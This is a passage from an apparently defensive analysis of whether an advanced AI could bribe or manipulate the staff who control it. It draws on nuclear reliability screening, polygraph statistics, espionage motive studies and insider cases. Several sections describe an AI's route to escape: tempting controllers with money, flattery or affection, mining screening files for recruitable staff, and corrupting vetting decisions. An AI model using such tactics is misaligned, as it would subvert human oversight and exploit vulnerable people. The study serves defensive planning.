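Abrams compiled the Defense Department's yearly figures for 1975 to 1990. Over this period the number of certified people fell from 119,625 to 66,510, probably because the country had fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and more automated guarding. Commanders decertified between 4% and 5% of certified people each year until 1983, and about 3% a year by the end of the decade. Altogether they removed about 66,000 people. (The yearly figures and the figures by cause both add up to 66,133, although one of Abrams's tables prints the total as 66,503.)

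| Reason for removal, 1975–90 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Drugs, alcohol and misconduct account for 57% of the removals. The categories don't include disloyalty, although a few of the people removed for misconduct may have been disloyal. Abrams attributes most of the fall in the removal rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. In surveys, the share of service members aged 18 to 25 who had used drugs in the past month fell from nearly 40% in 1980 to about 14% in 1985.

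The removal rate is therefore a poor estimate of p, the share of susceptible people. A sailor who smoked marijuana in 1979 had shown that he would break a rule, but not that he would sell a warhead. A sober, punctual colleague might have sold one if someone had offered him enough money.

Because commanders removed 1,900 people in 1990, Abrams concluded that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. This follows only if they served an average of at least a year between becoming unstable and being caught. If commanders caught them after an average of one month, about 160 would have been serving at any one time.

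But the figures leave out everyone whom commanders missed or chose to keep. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) describes an army missile battalion in which a married couple sold marijuana and said that 125 others in the unit used it. Twenty-three people in the case kept their PRP certification because there was no hard evidence against them. At another missile site, a company commander ignored a request for drug detection for three months because he knew he was unlikely to get replacements. A lab would have the same reason to overlook warning signs in a few engineers it could not easily replace.

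The Energy Department's figures shouldn't be compared with the military's 3–5%, because they are percentages of removals, not of everyone certified. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers removals between 1992 and 2000 from a forerunner of the HRP. Generally, less than 5% of each year's removals were related to loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others were administrative, such as retirements or late paperwork.

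### Four cases at one submarine base

The Bangor Submarine Base in Washington State had 1,024 certified people, who were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four cases connected with the base, all within about a year:

- In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the base's weapons facility. He had spent several weeks talking about suicide, puncturing his arms with a needle and thread, and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam.
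- In July Tommy Metcalf, one of the crew who would carry out an order to fire a submarine's 24 missiles, suffocated an elderly couple in their home.
- In August police arrested William Pawlyk, a reserve officer who had once commanded a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.
- In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, who had the same job as Metcalf on another submarine, shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, and then killed himself.

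All four had held PRP certification, and recent reviews had found no problems that might have led to its removal. There may have been nothing to find in Metcalf's case, since the navy reportedly saw no fault in his screening. But people around Jelly and Drizpaul had seen warning signs. Jelly would have lost his certification if someone had reported his behavior. Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors.

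None of the four tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, and Abrams chose Bangor because of these cases, so we cannot use them to estimate how often screening fails. They still give reason to doubt that screening would catch people who could be bribed, because severe mental disturbance ought to be easier to spot than a willingness to take a bribe, which may have no symptoms.

Abrams's papers also suggest that entry checks are not enough. He cites a study of 11,000 naval recruits in which about 1 in 12 left during their first enlistment because of psychiatric illness. His earlier paper quotes a 1963 finding that the most dangerous situations in the navy had involved people who showed no sign of disturbance when they began sensitive duties.

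Even continuous observation works only while the organisation can keep it up. The Defense Department described its Personnel Reliability Program as a peacetime measure that might be impractical in war. Abrams warned that unscreened people might then take charge of the weapons. An AI company that had to replace a whole night shift in an emergency would have a similar problem.

### Later reforms and figures

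In 2014, after incidents that included missile crews cheating on tests, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, the reviews found that the rules for reliability screening had become too complex. They also found that inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them instead of on whether their people were reliable. Inspectors have since shifted from auditing records towards asking staff how they would handle particular situations.

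Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force's programme covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at bases, or about three hours per person. An AI company could easily do that much administrative work for its most sensitive posts. It is harder to keep supervisors paying attention to the people they oversee once there is a form to fill in.

At the end of 2016, 10,603 people held PRP certification. A separate programme with similar standards covered another 36,464 Air Force security staff, so the number of people screened has fallen less since 1990 than the PRP figure alone suggests. The services still have to report on the PRP every year, but it is hard to find recent public figures on removals to compare with those from 1975 to 1990.

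### Why a good test flags mostly innocent people

Some people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examines how such tests perform when an employer uses them to look for something very rare. Its arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, including one for susceptibility to bribes.

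The council measures accuracy with an index, A, which is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest person. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The council considers 0.90 higher than polygraph screening is likely to achieve in practice, and uses it as an optimistic case.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and the examiner sets the threshold low enough to catch 8 of them. Even with an accuracy of 0.90, the test will also flag about 1,600 honest employees, or 200 for each spy it catches. An employee who fails is therefore more than 99% likely to be innocent. In a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, the same test would flag only about one innocent person for every five guilty ones.

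The base rate matters more than the quality of the test. In the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the council's report, lowering the accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the number of innocent people flagged per spy from 208 to 452. The council notes that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At that base rate, the more accurate test would flag about 20,000 innocent people per spy. These figures come from a simple model of how test scores vary, but the council expects other credible models to give similar orders of magnitude.

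In principle, investigators can look into everyone who fails and clear the innocent. The CIA once had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results. Some were effectively suspended for years, and a government commission described the effect on morale as devastating.

### What screening does to a group's risk

If 1 in 1,000 people is susceptible, an AI company with 1,000 controllers has a 63% chance that at least one of them is susceptible. The next table applies the council's model to this company, on the assumption that the test has an accuracy of 0.90 and the company removes everyone the test flags.

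| Share of susceptible people caught | Innocent people removed | Chance that a susceptible person remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (no test) | 0 | 63% |
| 20% | 4 | 55% |
| 50% | 35 | 39% |
| 80% | 166 | 18% |
| 90% | 298 | 10% |
| 99% | 696 | 1% |

If the test catches 80% of susceptible people, the risk falls to 18% and the company loses a sixth of its staff. If the company replaces them with people who have passed the same test, the risk is 21%, because some of the replacements may be susceptible too. To reduce the risk to 1%, the test must catch 99% of susceptible people, and the company would also lose about 70% of the staff who are not susceptible.

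Screening does more for a company that also makes people work in fixed pairs. If people's susceptibility is independent, a test that catches 80% of susceptible people reduces the risk of a susceptible pair 25-fold, from 0.05% to 0.002%, because both members have to get past the test.

False alarms also matter much less when a company needs only a few people. Suppose it has to choose 20 of its 1,000 staff to have the power to release its AI. The strictest threshold in the table would rule out about 700 of them and still leave 300 candidates. The chance that at least one of the 20 is susceptible would fall from 2% to under 0.1%. The people passed over could keep their jobs and need not come under suspicion. The National Research Council similarly argues that a stricter threshold makes more sense for job applicants, because a false alarm about an applicant usually does less harm than one about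 a trained employee.

### Testing for a choice that nobody has faced

No known test detects susceptibility with anything like this accuracy. A polygraph examiner looks for signs that someone is lying, but a susceptible controller may have nothing to lie about. The engineer in the first section, who would release an AI for $316 million, has never received such an offer. If an examiner asked whether she would accept one, she might say no and believe it.

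The nuclear programmes deal with this by looking at people's circumstances and conduct. GAO lists unpaid debts and unexplained wealth among the reasons for suspending or decertifying someone. The operator who owes $200,000 would probably attract attention, which is useful because he is the easiest of the three controllers to bribe. The engineer would pass, and so might the guard with the dying daughter, unless his supervisor knew about her illness and realised what it could lead him to do. Unexplained wealth could expose a controller who had already taken a bribe, but only if the AI had paid him in money, and the discovery might come too late.

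Personality tests are another option. In a 2019 study for the Pentagon, *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts. They found good evidence that some traits, such as narcissism and a tendency towards anger, are related to the risk that an insider will attack their organisation. But only a small minority of people with these traits ever attack, and only after further stress.

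Much of this research starts with known attackers and looks back at their personalities, which can make a trait seem more useful for screening than it is. For example, if 60% of attackers and 10% of other employees are narcissists, narcissism is six times as common among attackers. But if only 1 in 1,000 employees will become an attacker, only about 1 in 168 narcissistic employees will do so.

Baweja and colleagues concluded that it was too early to test every applicant to the Defense Department. They recommended starting with the highest-risk posts, and retesting people if colleagues or supervisors raise concerns, because risk changes over time. They expected applicants to misrepresent themselves, and advised using tests with built-in checks for dishonest answers. Such checks can detect applicants who pretend to be better than they are, but not those who are wrong about what they would do.

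It would also be very difficult to measure how well a test of susceptibility worked. To check whether it caught 80% of susceptible people, researchers would need a group of people known to be susceptible. If 1 in 1,000 people were susceptible, researchers would have to make a convincing offer to about 100,000 people to find 100 who were.

A company can more easily measure how its staff respond to an approach. It could stage fake approaches, as many companies do with phishing emails. A refusal would reveal little about the engineer's susceptibility, since an offer of $316 million is hard to fake. But the company would learn how many people report an approach, which can matter more than how many are susceptible, as the second section showed.

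### Colleagues who notice and say nothing

Both nuclear programmes depend on people reporting their colleagues. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, studied how often people with security clearances do this. They spoke to security and management staff in 20 government agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. Most reports came from people reporting themselves. Supervisors seldom reported anyone, and co-workers did so even less often.

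Focus group participants said they would report an obvious security threat. They were much less willing to report drinking, debts or trouble at home, because they did not see the connection to security and did not want to harm a colleague. They also feared repercussions for themselves, and many found the rules confusing.

Reports from co-workers have sometimes helped catch spies. Jonathan Pollard, a US naval intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, was caught after a co-worker reported seeing him leave the building with a package of top-secret material late on a Friday. Colleagues of another navy spy, Jerry Whitworth, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified papers home, but they assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

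This suggests that controllers would be more likely to report an AI that openly offered them a bribe than a colleague who seemed unhappy or short of money. The small favours an AI might ask for first could easily go unreported, since Whitworth's colleagues found an innocent explanation for conduct far more suspicious than a skipped check or a forwarded file.

Official records often fail to reach the security system too. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, took serious events from five Defense Department data sources and checked whether each one had also led to a report in the department's security system. Most had not:

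| Type of event | Share missing from the security system |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Sexual assaults | 82–92% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Positive drug tests | 91–98% |

Dickerhoof and colleagues counted an event as reported only if an entry of the right kind appeared within a set period, so late or mislabelled entries would make the problem look worse than it was. The figures also cover the whole department, not just its nuclear staff. Even so, some part of the government had already recorded these events, so reluctance to inform on a friend cannot fully explain why a drug test is missing from the security system. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommend sending such records to that system automatically, and an AI company could do the same with its access logs and disciplinary records.

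Losses at each step compound. Suppose that 60% of susceptible people show signs of it, that colleagues notice 50% of those signs, and that they report 20% of what they notice. The company would then hear about 6% of its susceptible people. Even if it removed all of them, the risk for 1,000 controllers would fall only from 63% to 61%.

There may be less research on these problems in future. The Pentagon research centre behind all three studies closed on 1 October 2024, according to *Personnel Security*, a web page of its parent office, OPA.

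### Deterrence and false confidence

A test that catches few people might still deter some. The National Research Council found signs that several agencies set a "friendly" threshold, so that hardly anyone fails. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department polygraph tests, only 290 people (3%) gave a significant response or volunteered important information. In the council's model, a threshold that flags 3% of honest people would catch just under half of spies if the test's accuracy were 0.90, and about a quarter if it were 0.80.

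The council thought polygraph tests probably deter some people, but found little scientific evidence on when they do. If everyone knew that nobody ever failed, the tests would presumably deter very few people.

The prospect of future tests gives controllers of an AI more reason not to commit a betrayal, because tests make exposure more likely. This should deter long-running betrayals most. A spy who passes on secrets for 15 years has to get through repeated tests, whereas a controller who releases an AI has to act only once. The next test will not deter a controller who expects the AI to be in charge by then.

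Screening can also lead people to trust a pass too much. The council met officials in several agencies who believed that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 staff are susceptible and that a test with an accuracy of 0.90 flags 3% of innocent people. About 1 in 1,800 of those who pass would still be susceptible. That is an improvement, but a company that relaxed a several-person rule because everyone had passed would lose more than it gained. The council warned that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, might easily have passed a series of tests like those the bureau later introduced.

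### Vetting at AI companies

The nuclear programmes' rules are public, but outsiders find it much harder to judge how AI developers vet their staff. One known example is the question about worthless shares that Anthropic's interviewers have asked candidates, which tests for only one motive and only at entry. The nuclear programmes also watch for changes in people after hiring them, and it is unclear how closely Anthropic and its rivals do the same.

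An AI company could copy some parts of those programmes fairly easily. It could interview the people in its most sensitive posts every year, suspend on full pay anyone it had doubts about, and make everyone report approaches from the AI. Other parts would be harder to copy. Nuclear staff agree to let officials review their medical, police and credit records, but a researcher with offers from several labs might refuse and join one that asked for less. The most cautious lab would then have the most trouble hiring.

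Unlike a nuclear weapon, an advanced AI might be able to read the screening files of the staff who control it. A record of each controller's debts, illnesses and grievances would be very helpful to an AI looking for someone to recruit.

Even a weak test could be valuable to an AI. The test in the table above that catches only 20% of susceptible people would help a company little, since the risk would still be 55%. But an AI could use the results as a list of people to approach. At a lab with 1,000 controllers, the list would contain about four innocent people, with an 18% chance of also containing someone susceptible. If 5% of innocent people report an approach, the AI would have about a 16% chance of success before anyone reported it, compared with 2% if it approached people at random.

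A company that screens its controllers therefore has good reason to keep the results on paper or on computers that its AI systems cannot reach. Letting an AI help decide who passes would be especially unwise, because the AI could approve people in order to recruit them later.

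## What records of espionage show about motive

Managers who look for warning signs need some idea of why people betray an employer. Few cases from AI companies are public, but the US government has decades of records on spies it has caught. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences in that period. It comes from the same Pentagon research centre as the work on underreporting in the last section.

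Coders recorded each person's circumstances and motives from newspapers, biographies and other public sources. Most of the 209 passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but the list also includes leakers and people who broke export laws. Herbig groups them by when they began, with 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards.

Money was a motive for 55% of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group. The coders recorded 134 motives for these people, many of whom had several, and 37 of the motives were money. Herbig's summary gives money as a motive for 28% of the group, down from 41% and 45% in the earlier ones, and divided loyalties for 22%, but these percentages are shares of recorded motives. The next table converts Herbig's counts into shares of people.

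| Motive | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties (putting another country or cause first) | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Disgruntlement, usually about work | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money is still the most common motive. Among the 67 most recent spies, it was the only or main motive for 25, and divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 24. Just seven spied for money alone.

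The motives that grew most were ingratiation and recognition. An AI could satisfy both without money, in ordinary conversation, by making a lonely controller feel loved or an overlooked one feel brilliant.

Coercion was a motive for 11 of the 209 people, and the main motive for nobody who began spying after 1979. That is much rarer than one might expect, since threats in theory work well on people who want little. We can't tell from this whether intelligence services seldom make threats or seldom succeed with them.

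Divided loyalties may also apply less well to AI. Of the 30 recent spies with this motive, 17 were naturalised citizens, and such spies often have relatives or friends in the country they help. No one has ties of birth or family to an AI. But the other 13 were born in the United States, so divided loyalties don't always come from being born abroad.

### How little many spies wanted

Public sources show whether 50 of the spies in the recent group were paid. Of these, 34 (68%) received nothing, and 13 of the other 16 received less than $100,000. The 68% figure makes spies look less interested in money than they were, because across all three groups the authorities caught half of the unpaid spies before they could pass on any information. About a quarter of the unpaid spies served another country or cause and did not ask for money.

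An appendix to the study lists the troubles that people had in the six months before they began to spy:

| Trouble | People | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed, or a strong wish for money | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| A new extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
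| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Greed is the category in this table closest to an unlimited desire for money, and debt was nearly twice as common. Herbig also looked for triggers, which are events that led someone with a long-running problem to decide to spy. For example, someone going through a divorce may cope until one more lawyer's bill arrives. The coders found an immediate financial crisis in 16 cases and a conflict at work or with another person in 16.

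Newspapers don't report every debt or affair, so the true figures are probably higher. The table also has no comparison group. If 20% of all cleared staff had trouble with debt, a debtor would be less than twice as likely as the average colleague to become a spy.

Benjamin Bishop was a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011. They became lovers, and she asked him for help with her research. He took classified documents home to answer her questions and gave her secrets that included nuclear war plans and details of missile defences. He changed her name to a man's on his security forms. His lawyer said that he had acted "for the love of a woman", and a court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

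Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for 30 years with his wife, Gwendolyn. He came from a wealthy family, and the couple owned a luxury flat and a small yacht. They took no payment. They admired the Cuban revolution and enjoyed the adventure. After he retired, Myers told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban that "it would be fun to get back in to it".

Neither case fits the idea that people stop being tempted once they have enough. Bishop wanted one relationship, a very limited want, and he valued it more than his loyalty and his freedom. The Myerses already had most of what money could buy. For the debtors, a sum that any foreign government could afford would often have been enough. Limited wants alone would not have stopped most of these people, so the first position has to depend mainly on how much people stand to lose by betrayal.

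The second position also needs adjusting if it is that the exception is someone extremely greedy. An organisation that watched only for greed would have missed most of the people in Herbig's study.

However, these records mostly concern people with low acceptance thresholds. Only four of the 209 are known to have received $1 million or more. No intelligence service offers $316 million, the price of the engineer in the first section, so someone like her could have had a spotless career and would not appear in the study. An AI that could afford her could also bribe other people with high thresholds, and the history of espionage provides almost no evidence about them.

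### Volunteers, recruits and age

Of the 66 recent spies for whom there is a record of how they started, 39 (59%) volunteered. Reporting gives little protection against volunteers, as the second section showed. If 59% of susceptible controllers volunteered, a group of 1,000 with a susceptible share of 1 in 1,000 would have a 45% chance of containing a volunteer. The real share of volunteers is probably below 59%, because the study omits people who would accept an offer but never seek one, unless somebody approached them.

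Foreign intelligence services brought in 16 of the 27 recruits, and friends or relatives brought in the other 11. Friends and relatives are the people most likely to share a grievance or a cause, and a rule that requires several people to act together is weakest when those people share one.

The recent spies were also older. When they began spying, 51% were 40 or over, compared with 24% in each of the earlier groups, partly because fewer of them were young soldiers and sailors. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) concluded that very few people seek access to secrets intending to spy. Most of the danger therefore develops after the entry checks, and later checks may miss it too. At least six of the study's 150 spies passed a security review while they were spying.

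### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy?*, an article in a CIA journal, explains espionage by three elements:

- **Personality.** Many spies are thrill-seeking, feel entitled to special treatment or want power over others, and lack the calm or sense of responsibility that would hold these traits in check.
- **Crisis.** The person is in acute distress, and spying looks like a solution or the only way out.
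- **Opportunity.** The person has access to secrets and can find a customer for them.

Each element can make the others worse. Difficult people lose more jobs, fall out with their families more often and get into more debt, and the stress then makes them more difficult. A recruiter who notices may deliberately make the crisis worse, for instance by encouraging a gambler to run up more debts.

Wilder's account draws on decades of case studies, including interviews with more than 40 imprisoned spies. It covers people who spied mainly for themselves, so it may fit the Myerses poorly. Herbig and Wiskoff found that only a quarter of known spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. Wilder says in a second article, *Why Spy Now?* (2017), that some crises are invisible, such as a silent rage over an old insult. That may well be true, but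 it makes the account hard to test, because almost any spy could be said to have had an invisible crisis.

According to the same article, the internet has made opportunity much easier to find, because a would-be spy can reach customers online. A controller of an AI would find it even more easily, because the controller already has access and the AI, which is the customer, is there on every shift. The AI could also learn early about a crisis in the controller's life, or help to cause one. An employer can ease some crises by paying off a debt or giving someone leave during a divorce, and it can reduce opportunity by making sure that nobody can act alone. It has much less influence over the personalities of people it has already hired.

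Some researchers think that people who spy for money often have a deeper motive. Herbig reports that a psychiatrist, Charney, interviewed three men who had spied for money and concluded that the underlying motive was usually an intolerable feeling of failure. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, first asked for $50,000 to pay his debts, but later said that he had cared less about what the money could buy than about what having it showed about him. If this is right, clearing a controller's debts might not remove the temptation. Three interviews are thin evidence, though, and people may prefer to remember being driven by wounded pride rather than by debt.

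Ames's next step shows how a small betrayal can create a new motive. A month after the first sale, he volunteered the names of every Soviet official he knew to be working for the United States. According to Wilder, these officials could warn the Americans that the CIA had a mole. Ames now needed to avoid exposure, and Moscow could help him do that. A controller who has done an AI one forbidden favour would have a similar reason to do it a second.

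Another theory, from Burkett (2013) as cited by Herbig, is that recruiters do someone a small favour and rely on the human habit of returning it. The requests can grow slowly. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote opinion papers for a friend's Chinese contact at $800 to $1,500 each. After he returned to government and regained his top secret clearance, some of his papers contained classified information.

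Fear of capture deterred some spies less than it should have. Wilder reports that many were certain they were too skilled to get caught. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, began spying after Ames was arrested, believing he could do better.

### How rare spies are

People who hold the first position can reasonably reply that there are very few of these cases. The National Research Council describes a way to estimate the base rate of espionage. It starts with the 139 Americans officially charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, adds the spies the government caught in secret and those it never caught, and divides the total by the number of people who had access to important secrets. The council did not calculate the rate because nobody knows how many spies were never caught.

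We can roughly estimate how common known spies are among people with top secret clearances. Of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group, 26 held one when they began to spy. Wilder reports 1,220,678 active top secret clearances in 2015. If, allowing for turnover, 3 million different people held one at some point between 1990 and 2015, the known spies are about 1 in 115,000. This estimate excludes the 29 people in Herbig's group who held no clearance. Across the whole study, about a third of the spies without clearance relied on an accomplice who had access, so a lab may need to consider its controllers' partners and friends as well.

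FBI cases provide a second estimate. Herbig and Wiskoff name two spies in the bureau, Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts, while the council counted one. Two spies among 100,000 agents, the council's figure, is a rate of 1 in 50,000.

The council considered whether the true number of serious cases might be ten times the number reported in the press. The next table shows what this would mean for 1,000 controllers if they were as likely to be susceptible as these people were to spy.

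| Actual spies for each known spy | Rate among top secret holders | Risk with 1,000 controllers | Rate among FBI agents | Risk with 1,000 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 115,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 50,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 in 11,500 | 8% | 1 in 5,000 | 18% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,150 | 58% | 1 in 500 | 86% |

The number of uncaught spies matters far more than the choice between the two populations, and there is a little evidence about it. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff knew of roughly 130 people who had begun to spy before 1991. Fifteen years later, Herbig's list contained 142 who had begun before 1990, only about a dozen more. This suggests that most spies who ever become publicly known do so within a couple of decades, but we can't learn anything from it about those who never do, or whose cases remain classified.

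No data rule out a ratio of 100.

The spying rate could also be a poor guide to p, the susceptible share, even if we knew it exactly. Most people with clearances have never received an offer from a foreign power, let alone one tailored to their own troubles. An AI could make such an offer to every controller it works with, so p could be much higher than the spying rate. But releasing an AI that might kill everyone is a bigger step than passing documents to Cuba, which is a reason to expect p to be lower.

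For a very small group, the first position looks strong on these figures. If 20 people could release an AI and 1 in 5,000 people were susceptible, the chance that at least one of the 20 was susceptible would be about 0.4%.

### The spies missing from the record

Uncaught spies probably differ from caught ones in their motives as well. The National Research Council cites a finding that 38% of the spies caught since 1978 were caught on their first attempt. Many of the known spies were junior staff who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets. Spending can also give a spy away, so someone who spies for a cause and takes no money leaves fewer traces. Of the 209 spies in Herbig's study, 44 showed unexplained wealth while they were spying.

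This could distort the motive figures a great deal. Suppose that half of all spies want money and half serve a cause, and that the authorities catch 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Money would then be the motive in 75% of known cases. An AI company that learned about motives only from known cases would focus too much on debt and too little on conviction.

Even for known spies, the motives are partly guesswork. Herbig's coders could not interview anyone, and she describes their ranking of motives as subjective. People who have been caught also tend to describe their motives favorably. Bishop's lawyer, for instance, had an incentive to tell a judge that Bishop acted out of love.

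The FBI may have better evidence that it has not published. In some cases its agents pose as foreign spies and try to recruit people. Robert Hoffman, a retired navy technician, received a letter from "Vladimir" asking for his technical expertise and agreed within hours. He later delivered secrets about tracking submarines, and a court sentenced him to 30 years in prison. If the bureau disclosed how many people had refused or reported such letters, we would have a rare measure of how people respond to what looks like a real offer. The measure would still be biased, because agents choose targets who already look suspicious.

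### Recent cases in technology companies

The best-documented recent case from an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files on the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer after he had begun copying the files. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his ID card to make it look as though he was at work.

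In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. But in June the judge wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would help the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

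The jury and the judge disagreed about whom Ding was trying to help, even though they had sat through the same 11-day trial. Herbig's coders had to answer such questions using newspapers.

Ding's case also suggests a kind of temptation that few Cold War spies faced. He wanted to build a successful AI company, and he took technical knowledge. An advanced AI could produce such knowledge and pass it to an ambitious engineer in the course of ordinary work, without moving any money. This kind of ambition may have no clear limit, since a founder can always hope for a bigger company.

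Ding's legal penalty was light. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, and sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Even that exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him. In another case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time already served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

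Hoffman's 30-year sentence shows that courts can be far harsher when the secrets are military. If the law treats the theft of AI technology as an ordinary commercial crime, it adds little to what a controller stands to lose by betrayal, and companies must rely more on conscience, loyalty and the difficulty of acting alone.

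## Case studies of insiders and of rules that require several people

Organisations that rely on loyalty tend to overestimate it. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collects mistakes that nuclear sites, armies, banks and bodyguard units made with insiders. In *How governments and companies can prevent the next insider attack*, Bunn and Sagan (2017) call one of the most common mistakes "not in my organization". Employers who choose their staff carefully are especially prone to it. They praise their staff's loyalty to keep morale high, and managers come to believe the praise.

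In 1984, Indira Gandhi's security staff took death threats seriously, but they reorganised her protection to stop attackers from outside. When officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of her guards, including a personal favourite, later killed her.

A clean background check can create the same false confidence. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1992. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access to parts of them. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested Mobley in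 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors for years, and two of them had called him a ticking time bomb, according to CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford. The Army kept two sets of files on him. The official forms, which it used to decide promotions, had mostly yes-or-no boxes and were almost entirely positive. Each base also kept more candid notes, but threw them away when an officer moved on. The Army was short of psychiatrists and dismissing one took a lot of work, so his superiors transferred him to Fort Hood, and the officer who arranged the transfer told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst."

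### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefence laboratory.

The Army hired Ivins in December 1980 and gave him a secret clearance without a psychiatric evaluation. By then he had told a psychiatrist that he had thought through plans to kill Nancy Haigwood, a fellow researcher who had rejected his friendship, according to Los Angeles Times' *The anthrax killings* (2011). He had also stolen the notebook that held the data for her doctorate. Over the next two decades, more people learned that something was wrong:

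- In July 2000 he told a counsellor that he had recently planned to poison a former assistant, and that he had cyanide.
- A junior therapist asked her boss whether she should warn possible victims. He told her to write a report, then decided not to read it because it was too long, according to CISAC.
- Ivins wrote to a former colleague about "paranoid, delusional thoughts". He even imagined a newspaper headline about a paranoid man working with deadly anthrax.
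- A woman at the laboratory told her boss that she was afraid of him. The boss suggested that she work in another part of the building for a while, because Ivins would soon retire.
- In early 2002 Haigwood told the FBI that she thought he was unstable.

Despite all this, the Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, and he could work with the strain of anthrax used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

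A panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, later reviewed Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. They found that his history would have disqualified him from a secret clearance if the Army had known about it, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Ivins left this history off his yearly medical forms, but he had signed waivers that let investigators read his records, and had given them the name of a psychiatrist he saw about a year before he was hired. The investigators never interviewed her. On some clearance forms, he put question marks beside the questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

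His colleagues saw more of him than any investigator did, but they liked him. He juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for people who were leaving. They explained his odder behavior as "Bruce being Bruce". In his last months at the laboratory, many of them noticed his decline but did not report it.

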